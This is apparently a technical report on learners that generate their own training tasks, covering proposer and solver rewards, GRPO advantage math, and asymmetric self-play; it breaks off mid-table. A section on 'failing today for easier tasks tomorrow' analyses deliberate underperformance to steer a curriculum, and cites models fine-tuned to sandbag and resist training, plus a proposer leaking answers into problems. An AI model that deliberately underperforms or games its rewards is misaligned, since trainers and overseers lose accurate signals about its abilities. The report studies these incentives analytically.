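# Learners that generate their own training tasks and the incentive to propose easy problems

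## How a learner can set its own tasks

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. People usually supply the tasks, but some systems generate their own, using a *proposer* that generates tasks and a *solver* that attempts them and learns from the results. The sequence of tasks the solver trains on is its *curriculum*. The proposer also learns by reinforcement, so the curriculum depends heavily on what the designers reward the proposer for. A poorly chosen reward can fill the curriculum with tasks from which the solver learns nothing.

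In each round, the proposer generates a task, such as predicting the output of a short Python program on a given input. The solver attempts the task several times, and its attempts differ because its answers are partly random. A *verifier*, a program that decides whether an answer is right, marks each attempt; in this case, it runs the Python code and compares the output with the solver's answer. The share of attempts that succeed is the *solve rate*, written s, which estimates the solver's true probability of success on that task, written p. Training then makes the solver more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts, and the proposer more likely to generate the kind of task that earned it a high reward. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single language model in both roles; other systems use two separate networks.

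### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *policy* is the rule a learner uses to choose its actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, defines the *return* as the total reward the learner collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The distinction between reward and return matters for a robot, which may collect reward at every step, but mostly disappears for a language model answering a maths question, because the model receives a single reward at the end. In that case, the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole answer counts as one action.

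Training aims to raise the expected return, and the methods in this report mostly do so with a *policy gradient*. For any answer y to a prompt x, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters θ so that y becomes more probable. A policy-gradient method samples some answers and moves the parameters along each of these directions, by an amount that depends on a score Ψ. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), writes the general shape as

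Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. A positive score makes the answer more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

The simplest choice for Ψ is the return itself, which works on average but is noisy. If rewards are 0 or 1, a failed attempt produces no update, and a success on a trivial task scores as much as a success on a very hard one. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward on that prompt. If the baseline does not depend on the particular answer, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates much less erratic. The result estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better this answer did than the policy's typical answer to the same prompt. A correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets right has an advantage close to zero.

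For years, the standard source of reward for language models was a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a simpler method, which replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. This restricts training to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and some kinds of instruction following, but it removes a reward model that the policy can exploit with wrong answers that score well.

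The baseline has to come from somewhere too. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

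*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a trained reward model. RLVR keeps the formula and substitutes a verifier.

### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO compares a solver's attempts with one another, so its update depends on the attempts having different outcomes. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at one task and the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then yields these values:

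| Correct attempts | Solve rate s | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case, and the task then contributes nothing to the update. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the learner has no successful attempts to favor over failed ones.

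The last column has a direct meaning. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on one task equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts. The contrast sets the update's direction, and the standard deviation, which is largest when the attempts split evenly between correct and incorrect, scales its size.

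The same pattern holds for the true success probability p. A single attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is p. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² when it succeeds and p² when it fails. Weighting each by its probability gives the variance:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 by p = 0.9. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity *learnability*, as do several designers of proposer rewards.

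How closely the learning signal follows p(1 − p) depends on the algorithm. With a plain baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the signal's strength is proportional to p(1 − p). Bay and Yearick and *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) both find that GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, flattens the curve to the square root of p(1 − p). The peak stays at 0.5, but tasks with p closer to 0 or 1 keep more of their weight. Foster and colleagues write that the division removes the dependence on learnability altogether. This is compatible with the square-root result because they work with an upper bound made of two factors, and the division removes p from only one of them.

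A second reason to avoid the extremes is that a group may show no disagreement by chance. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. At eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups would carry no signal. Larger groups would lower that share, but 11.2% of the problems had a recorded solve rate of exactly 0 or 1, and for those the formula predicts no signal at any group size.

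Training on better-chosen tasks does seem to help. At each step, Foster and colleagues drew four times as many questions as they needed, let the model try each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest s(1 − s). With PPO on the MATH dataset, this raised final test accuracy from 19.1% to 21.8%, and the model matched the ordinary run's best score in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training time fell by somewhat less than the number of steps. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which reached higher average accuracy after training on about 862 problems of intermediate difficulty than after training on the mixture of roughly 7,000 they came from.

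The theory is weaker than its summaries sometimes suggest. Foster and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on improvement, so the improvement must be small where the variance is small, but high variance does not guarantee a large improvement. Their conference abstract nevertheless says they prove that their method maximises expected improvement. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* does cite a lower bound, by Bae and colleagues, for rewards without GRPO's division. But both bounds concern the solver's success on the kind of task it is training on, and a good score on self-made tasks is worth little unless the skill carries over to other tasks.

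### Why anyone wants self-generated tasks

Selecting from a fixed collection works only while the collection contains tasks of the right difficulty, and that fails at both ends.

Very hard tasks give sparse rewards. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the solver succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, and a group of 64 only about 6% of the time. Nearly all the computation spent on such a task produces no update, so p barely rises and the solver keeps failing. A proposer could in principle supply easier tasks that lead up to the hard one.

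As the solver improves, more tasks become too easy for it to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training system, reports that the number of prompts the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training. The system therefore samples extra prompts and discards those on which the attempts all succeed or all fail. This keeps each batch full of usable tasks but creates no new ones, and more sampling is needed as the usable share shrinks.

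So the shortage is mainly of problems at the right difficulty for a particular solver at a particular moment. *MagicBeanStalk* pooled about 78,000 open-source maths problems and found that only 12.2% were neither too hard nor stale by its own classification. People can write more, but that costs money. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks. Zhao and colleagues doubt that human effort can keep up as models improve and, more speculatively, worry that human-written tasks may have little to offer a system more capable than people.

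Training can also reuse problems that have become too easy. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes problems that a model already solves on nearly every attempt and has the model continue from the opening of a failed attempt, so that failures become common enough to learn from. This improved the model as much as training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty. A proposer that worked well would go further than reusing an existing collection, because it could keep adjusting the difficulty as the solver improved.

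### Three families, and three ways to go wrong

Researchers have built proposers in three main settings. In *asymmetric self-play*, the proposer, often called Alice, acts in the same environment as the solver, Bob, which must then repeat or undo what Alice did. In *environment design*, the proposer constructs the environment itself, such as by placing the walls of a maze. One such system, PAIRED, rewards the proposer according to *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the solver's return. *Language-model proposers* write tasks as text or code. They produce programming puzzles in *Absolute Zero*, conjectures for a theorem prover in formal mathematics, and, in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), multi-step jobs for software agents that train without any human-written tasks.

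In all of these settings, a curriculum can go wrong because its tasks are trivial, impossible, or solvable but of no use to the solver.

The solver's probability of success, p, is 1 on trivial tasks and 0 on impossible ones. Impossible tasks include contradictory questions, questions for which the verifier's answer is wrong, and tasks too hard for any solver. Measured solve rates help identify both trivial and impossible tasks, but imperfectly. If a solver fails all eight attempts at a task, the task may be impossible, but a solver with p = 0.05 would also fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

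Useless tasks are harder to catch, because their solve rates can look ideal. For example, a program can check whether the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is even, but a solver that cannot run code has to guess. Its solve rate p is then about 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, yet training can at most make the solver memorise one answer. Real cases are less obvious. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe theorem proposers that tend toward artificially complex statements of no fundamental interest. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models stop improving during long runs. It adds a third role, a guide that scores each proposed problem for its relevance to unsolved targets and for how clean and natural it is. Foster and colleagues found a milder form of the problem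 with human-written questions, where even training on highly learnable ones did not always raise test performance.

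## Where the incentive to propose easy problems comes from

A proposer has an incentive to generate easy problems whenever its score includes the solver's successes. Nobody has to intend this. When one model plays both roles, the obvious objective is the sum of the two rewards, and a sum credits each role for the other's results. Zhao and colleagues define the goal of *Absolute Zero* as such a sum:

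J(θ) = E[ r_propose + λ · r_solve ]

Here r_propose is the reward for the task, r_solve is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is a non-negative weight on solving. E averages over the tasks the model proposes and the answers it then gives, and the same parameters θ produce both. Zhao and colleagues do not expand the gradient of this objective, so the expansion below and the λ example after it are this report's own.

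### The gradient of a summed reward

The parameters affect J by two routes, since they determine both which tasks the model proposes and how well it answers them. Let π(x) be the probability that the model proposes task x, and let f(p) be the proposer's average reward for a task that the solver gets right with probability p. A proposed task then contributes f(p) + λp to the objective, and the product rule gives

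∇J = E[ (f(p) + λp) · ∇log π(x) + (f′(p) + λ) · ∇p ]

The direction ∇log π(x) makes this proposal more likely, and ∇p makes a correct answer to it more likely. (*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general method for gradients that pass through several sampling steps, of which this is a small case.) Multiplying out the brackets leaves four terms:

| Term | What it changes | What earns the credit |
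|---|---|---|
| f(p) · ∇log π(x) | the proposals | the proposer's own reward |
| λp · ∇log π(x) | the proposals | the solver's success |
| λ · ∇p | the answers | the solver's success |
| f′(p) · ∇p | the answers | a higher reward for the proposer |

A designer presumably wants each role to learn from its own reward, but summing the rewards also produces the other two terms. The term λp · ∇log π(x) reinforces a proposal in proportion to how often the solver succeeds on it, so it favours easy tasks. The term f′(p) · ∇p adjusts the solver's answers to raise the proposer's reward. If that reward is higher for harder tasks, f′ is negative and this term makes wrong answers more likely.

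Sharing credit across roles can be appropriate. In *CoSTA* (2026), one model acts as both a coordinator and a worker to answer questions about dated facts, and both roles learn from a single reward for the final answer. *CoSTA* proves that this shared reward gives each role the correct gradient for its own part, given how the other currently behaves. This suits roles that both exist to produce the same correct answer, but a proposer and a solver have different jobs.

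### What λ does

*Absolute Zero* rewards a proposal with 1 − s when the solve rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, and with 0 otherwise. Under the summed objective, a task with a solve rate between the extremes therefore earns its proposal a total credit of

(1 − s) + λs = 1 − (1 − λ)s

A task that the solver always gets right earns 0 + λ, and one that it never gets right earns nothing. If the solver makes enough attempts for s to be close to p, the weight on the solver's own success, f′(p) + λ, is λ − 1. Three values of λ show the pattern:

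| λ | Credit at s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 | Weight on solver success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | +1 |

No value of λ gives both the proposer and the solver the right incentive. With λ below 1, hard tasks earn the proposer the most, as intended, but the solver's weight is negative, so training makes its answers worse. With λ equal to 1, every solvable task earns the same credit because 1 − s and s always add up to 1, so the solver has nothing to learn from. With λ above 1, the solver learns to succeed, but the best proposal is a trivial task.

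A small number of attempts softens this without removing it. With n attempts, the rule 1 − s pays 1 − p on average, and the exception for unsolved tasks takes away 1 whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The average total credit is therefore

C(p) = 1 − (1 − λ)p − (1 − p)^n

The weight on the solver's success is the slope of this curve, so training pushes p toward the same peak in both roles. For eight attempts and λ = 0.5, the peak is at p ≈ 0.33, so a solver that gets more than a third of its tasks right would learn to get fewer right. At λ = 1, the slope is positive everywhere below p = 1, but at p = 0.5 it is only a sixteenth of the slope the solver's own reward would give, and the easiest tasks again get the highest reward.

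When λ = 1, C(p) reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) initially used a reward with exactly this average. Their model turns its own correct solutions to hard maths problems into new problems that should have the same answer, and a new problem was rewarded if the model could reach that answer at least once. The model exploited this by putting excessive hints, or even the answer itself, into the problem. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only problems with a solve rate inside a middle band. They do not report how often the leaks occurred, but the drift towards easier problems is consistent with the formula.

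Adding the proposer's and solver's rewards together can create an incentive to propose easy problems, even when the proposer's own reward favors hard ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one model plants bugs in real code repositories and then repairs them. A valid bug with a solve rate s between 0 and 1 earns the proposer 1 − 1.8s, while each repair attempt earns the solver +1 or −1, which averages 2s − 1. Wei and colleagues point out that these incentives are opposed, since the proposer gains from a lower s and the solver from a higher one. If the two rewards were added with equal weight, the total would be 0.2s, and the best bug to plant would be one that every attempt repairs. Wei and colleagues avoid this by keeping the two rewards separate.

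### Separate credit for each role

The remedy is to score a proposal only with the proposer's reward and an answer only with the solver's:

Δθ ∝ A_propose · ∇log π(x) + A_solve · ∇log π(y | x)

Each A is an advantage calculated from that role's reward alone, so the solver's successes no longer appear as a separate bonus in the proposal's score. This removes λp · ∇log π(x). The solver's successes still affect the proposer through r_propose, but only in the way the designer chose. The update treats A_propose as a fixed number attached to the proposal, so it never passes the proposer's reward back to the answers that helped determine it. This removes the other unwanted term, f′(p) · ∇p.

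The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues published standardises rewards much as GRPO does, but takes the mean and standard deviation only from samples with the same role and type of task. With two roles and three types of coding task, there are six baselines. The weight λ appears in the stated objective but not in the update, where it would have little effect because multiplying all the solver's rewards by λ would also multiply their mean and standard deviation, and the factor would cancel. The summed objective therefore describes *Absolute Zero* only loosely, and the perverse incentives of that objective do not apply to the algorithm as written.

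Each role now usually learns from its own reward, as in the standard loop that *CompassPlay* (2026) describes, even if the two roles share weights. If they do, an update for one role can still disturb the other, but no reward pushes the disturbance in a particular direction.

Adding the two roles' *losses* is also harmless, although it looks much like adding their rewards. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate advantage for each role, build a loss from each, and only then sum the losses with a coefficient. The coefficient changes how strongly the model learns each role, but a proposal still gets no bonus when it is answered correctly.

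Separate rewards remove the unwanted terms, while separate baselines prevent a different problem, in which a common average makes the learning signal erratic or cancels it. Suppose proposals earn 0.3 on average and answers earn 0.7. An ordinary proposal then looks bad against the common average of 0.5, and an ordinary answer looks good, whatever their merits. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains a language model on zero-sum games against itself, tested training without role-specific baselines. At around step 150, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, and its gradients shrank to almost zero.

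The cancellation is exact in one special case. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model whose single response is used as both players' move in a zero-sum game. The response earns r in one role and −r in the other. If both scores enter one GRPO group, the group mean is zero and the two advantages are equal and opposite. Both multiply the same gradient, so every update is zero apart from any penalty for drifting from the starting model. A proposer and a solver write different texts, so their updates would not cancel exactly, but the result is still a good reason not to pool opposed rewards.

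### Rewarding the proposer only for failure

If a bonus for the solver's success produces easy tasks, a designer might instead reward the proposer for the solver's failure, using a reward of 1 − s with no exception at s = 0. The average reward is then 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0, so the proposer does best by proposing impossible tasks. The solver fails every attempt and, as the previous section explained, receives no update. The proposer has no incentive to change because it already receives the maximum reward.

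The exception for unsolved tasks moves the optimum a long way. With separate credit, the proposer's average reward in *Absolute Zero* is 1 − p − (1 − p)^n, which peaks at

p* = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

The proposer's expected reward peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26 for eight attempts and about 0.06 for 64. More attempts make it easier to tell a very hard task from an impossible one, so the proposer can aim for harder tasks without losing its reward. The reward that Wei and colleagues use is the same curve stretched and shifted, so it peaks at the same solve rate. They put the best target at around 0.2 for eight attempts.

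Kuba and colleagues tried something close to the pure-failure reward. Their proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score on an instruction, where a reward model assigns the scores. The sample instructions in their paper become harder to satisfy as training goes on. The sample after 500 iterations is a question about how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. After 1,000, it is a request for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, for a new programming language that combines Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. Three samples are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the last two look more like impossible requests than useful exercises.

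Kuba and colleagues kept the system usable with two additions. They credit the first, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's text, with preventing meaningless adversarial instructions. The second is a quality score from 0 to 7 that the original model assigns to each exchange. They added it after some runs degenerated, for instance when the solver learned to answer in Python because one reward model scored such answers highly, whatever the question. Both roles receive the quality score. Five of its seven points concern the solver's response, so the proposer again gets some reward when the solver does well, this time by design.

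The quality score made little difference to the main result. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the score beat the original model 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% for a model trained without it and 40.9% for one given ordinary training on an existing set of instructions. Two identical models would each win a third of the time and tie the rest. A failure reward can therefore still improve a model over a limited run if something else keeps the tasks sensible.

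*Search Self-play* (2025) uses a stricter safeguard. The proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question that should lead to it, and the two roles then compete over whether the solver can find the answer by searching. The solver must also be able to answer the question when given retrieved documents. The two roles cooperate on this test, which the paper includes because the proposer could otherwise win easily by writing a faulty question.

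A task can have a proven answer and still be too hard for the solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one model to write optimisation problems as short stories and to turn such stories back into working code. Over 15 rounds, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the verified problems, solved 32.3% in some attempts, and solved the remaining 12% every time. The system filters problems by solve rate before training on them, but by then it has already used the computation for the attempts.

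### Failing today for easier tasks tomorrow

Separate credit removes the solver's incentive to fail within a round. Wei and colleagues say their solver could do worse on a task but has no incentive to. This is less clear over many rounds, because the solver's results influence which tasks it receives next.

*DARC* (2026) uses a toy model in which the difficulty of the proposer's questions depends on the solver's ability. The solver has ability φ, each question has difficulty τ, and the chance of success is a logistic function of φ − τ. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, which happens at τ = φ, so a solver that seems less able would receive easier questions. *DARC* uses the model to explain why training the two roles together is unstable and does not discuss deliberate failure, but the model also suggests when failing on purpose would raise the solver's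 total reward. An honest solver succeeds on half its tasks. A solver that fails everything for a while loses half a point per round by comparison, then gains less than half a point per round on the easier questions that follow, until the proposer catches up. It therefore comes out ahead only if the easy period lasts longer than the failing period, which requires a proposer that lowers the difficulty quickly or raises it slowly.

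Some curricula are slow to raise the difficulty of their tasks. In *Learning with AMIGo* (2020), a teacher sets goals for a student and earns a reward when the student needs at least t* steps to reach them. The threshold t* goes up by one only after the student has reached a goal in more than t* steps ten times in a row. A student that failed every tenth goal would succeed 90% of the time, but t* would never rise.

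Ordinary training would not normally find such a strategy, because each answer's score covers only the current task. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when another part of the training process does respond to later benefits. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the reward stays the same.

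Their clearest experiment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point in the current round, while cooperating always adds a full point to the next round. Cooperating corresponds to a solver giving up reward now for an easier task later. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to consider only the current reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

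With a simple policy-gradient learner, agents almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, particularly when replacements were frequent. The individual learners were as short-sighted as before, but those that happened to cooperate had better conditions, so they scored higher and were copied more often.

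A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step by removing its randomness. Again the plain learner passed, but large populations under the outer loop often made the worse prediction now to get an easier one later.

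Population-based training revealed the incentive even when it replaced learners after every step, so selection over long periods was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation goes together with high current rewards. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, so leaving future rewards out of the objective is not a complete defence.

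Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner gets the benefit of one learner's sacrifice. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the plain learner, though with ten learners and replacement at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where articles changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users more. Among learners with over 60% accuracy, it changed users more even at the same accuracy.

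None of these experiments includes a proposer, so they apply to self-play only by analogy. The analogy is closest for a developer who trains several solvers, each with its own proposer, and keeps the ones with the highest solve rates on their own tasks. This would favour any solver whose failures had made its tasks easier. Selecting solvers by their scores on a fixed external test would avoid the problem, because failing in training does not make that test easier.

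Language-model training can also directly credit actions in one episode for rewards in later ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gives an agent several tries and adds discounted rewards from later tries to the score for its earlier actions, which encourages it to explore first and then use what it learned. Every try starts from the same state, so an early failure cannot make a later try easier. If a proposer chose each new task based on the last result, the same scoring rule would reward an early failure whenever the discounted later gains exceeded the reward the agent gave up by failing.

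Searches of research preprints found no report of a self-play solver that failed on purpose to steer its curriculum. The nearest case is in *Trial without Error* (2017), which describes agents playing the Atari game Road Runner, where the levels are fixed. The agents learn to die at a precise moment on the first level so that they repeat part of it, because they score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces this behavior because the points earned after the death count toward the same return. Language models can also underperform deliberately. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform selectively during reinforcement learning, and the models successfully resisted training. However, the models were influencing what they learned, not which tasks they received.

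## Asymmetric self-play: paying the proposer for the solver's extra time

One way to keep a proposer from setting impossible tasks is to make it perform each task before the solver attempts it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) bases asymmetric self-play on this idea. The proposer, Alice, and the solver, Bob, are separate policies that take turns controlling the same body, such as a simulated car or worm, so Bob can in principle do whatever Alice has just done.

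### The game and its two rewards

Each episode begins in some state s₀. Alice acts until she chooses a special stop action, and her actions determine Bob's task. In the *undo* version, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and must return to s₀. In the *repeat* version, the environment resets to s₀ and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. The undo version needs an environment where actions are more or less reversible, and the repeat version needs one that can be reset.

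The game is meant to teach Bob how the environment works. Training mixes it with episodes of a separate target task, which Bob attempts without Alice.

If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ · t_B

where γ is a constant that brings these rewards to the same scale as those of the target task. An episode lasts at most t_max steps, and if Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A. With t_max = 100 and γ = 1, Alice's reward works out as follows:

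| Bob's result | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds as quickly as Alice | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Succeeds slowly | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Fails a short task | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Fails a longer task | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Fails a very long task | 60 | 40 | 0 |

When Bob fails, Alice's reward is t_max − 2t_A, if that is positive. Each extra step she takes lowers it by two, because the step adds one to her time and takes one from Bob's. Her reward is therefore highest for the quickest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is probably just beyond what he has learned. Once Bob can do the task as fast as she can, her reward for it is zero. The formula also gives different rewards for the first two rows, which a solve rate would score identically.

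The undo version lets Alice keep earning reward from an action that is quick to take but slow to reverse, because t_B stays high however good Bob becomes. Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that she may then concentrate on that one challenge. They used only the repeat version for Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to escape a valley, because the car rolls down the slope far more easily than it climbs.

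### The argument that Bob becomes optimal

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, the game ends with Bob able to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. They consider an equilibrium, where neither policy can improve while the other stays the same. The argument has two steps:

1. Alice must be earning zero. If she earned anything on some task, Bob would be taking longer than she did, so he could improve by taking the fastest route.
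2. Now suppose Bob is slower than necessary on some task. If Alice ever sets that task, Bob could improve. If she never sets it, she could start setting it, take the fastest route herself and earn a positive reward. Either way, the two were not in equilibrium.

The argument assumes a finite number of states, a policy stored as a table with a separate entry for each situation instead of as a neural network, and starting states that cover the whole environment. It also assumes either the repeat version or perfect reversibility. Actions must have predictable results too. Otherwise, Alice could throw ten dice and stop, and no policy would let Bob reliably repeat the result. There is also an unstated condition that the time limit must be more than twice the length of the longest route, because a task that takes Alice half the time limit or more earns her no reward even when Bob fails.

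The argument does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium. Sukhbaatar and colleagues offer no guarantee for neural networks, and they point out that policy-gradient methods improve a policy only in small steps, so Alice may never discover the tasks at which Bob is slow. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) later made a similar equilibrium argument for simulated traffic. Its teacher must show that each scenario is solvable, and a student in equilibrium with that teacher should pass every scenario that has a reasonably realistic solution.

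### What the game taught Bob

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the method in five environments and ran each experiment ten times. The table includes VIME and SimHash, two methods that reward an agent directly for exploring.

| Environment | Version | What counts as the same state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 25 positions | Undo | Same position | About as good as a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions |
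| Maze with a light, a key and a door | Both | All visible objects match | Much faster than training on the target task alone |
| Mountain Car | Repeat | Position and speed within a distance of 0.2 | Comparable to VIME and SimHash |
| Swimming worm that gathers apples | Undo | Location within 0.3 | Earlier rewards than VIME and SimHash, with a final score similar to SimHash's |
| Building soldiers in StarCraft | Repeat | At least as many units and minerals as Alice had | Faster than an exploration bonus, with a higher final score |

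The curriculum is clearest in the maze, where Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two and three. When the researchers replaced her with a policy that acted at random, it never used more than one object, and Bob learned the target task more slowly. In the corridor, a random Alice helped at first but then held Bob back, because he never practised long journeys.

These comparisons count only the steps spent on the target task, not those spent on self-play. That makes sense if rewards for the target task are the scarce resource, but not if simulation time is. In one version of the worm experiment, self-play supplied 75% of the training steps, so the total was four times the number counted.

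The benefit also depends on how much the game resembles the target task. In the maze's target task, the light is always off at the start. When the light was off at the start of only 30% of self-play episodes, the undo version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. Alice usually found the light on and learned to turn it off, so Bob learned to turn it on by undoing her work but not by repeating it.

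The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same state, and the table shows how much those decisions vary. The worm only has to return to the right place, whatever its joint angles. In the maze, Bob doesn't have to restore anything he would be unable to see, so if an undo episode began in the dark, he can leave the door in the wrong position. A looser definition makes the game playable but also means Bob has fewer skills to learn.

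### How Alice gets stuck

Alice maximises her average reward, so she has no incentive to vary her tasks once she has found the one that earns the most. In the worm environment, she developed a preferred direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices with a penalty for behaving alike, but did not test this.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which proposes a rival method, reports a more serious failure. In a maze where Bob controlled a moving point, he failed to learn the way to the goal from more than 40% of the starting positions. One of the two reasons the paper gives is that Alice's actions came from a single bell curve, so she tended to settle on one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had divided continuous actions into bins, which lets a policy favor several different actions at once.

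The second reason is the reward. Suppose Alice has learned to reach, in ten steps, a spot Bob cannot return from, and Bob then learns to return in six. Her reward drops to max(0, 6 − 10) = 0. If Bob is also faster everywhere nearby, small changes to her route earn zero too, and she has nothing to learn from. The paper demonstrated this with an artificial Bob who could return from anywhere within a set radius. Alice learned to stop just outside that radius, and she kept stopping in the same place after the researchers enlarged it.

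Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that Bob is unlikely to improve so suddenly in practice. That is a fair objection to the artificial demonstration, but it does not explain the result in the maze, where Bob learned normally.

### A robot arm that learns from Alice's solutions

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) scaled up the repeat version. Alice controls a simulated robot arm for a fixed number of steps and rearranges objects on a table. Bob then starts from the original arrangement and must reproduce hers, with every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. An episode contains up to five goals. Once Bob fails at one, his remaining turns count as failures, but Alice keeps setting goals.

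The system checks each goal before Bob's turn. If no object has moved, Bob could succeed by doing nothing, so the goal is invalid and the episode ends. The same happens if an object has fallen off the table. If an object lies outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see, Bob still attempts the goal, but Alice pays a penalty of 3. She earns 1 for any valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails:

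| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
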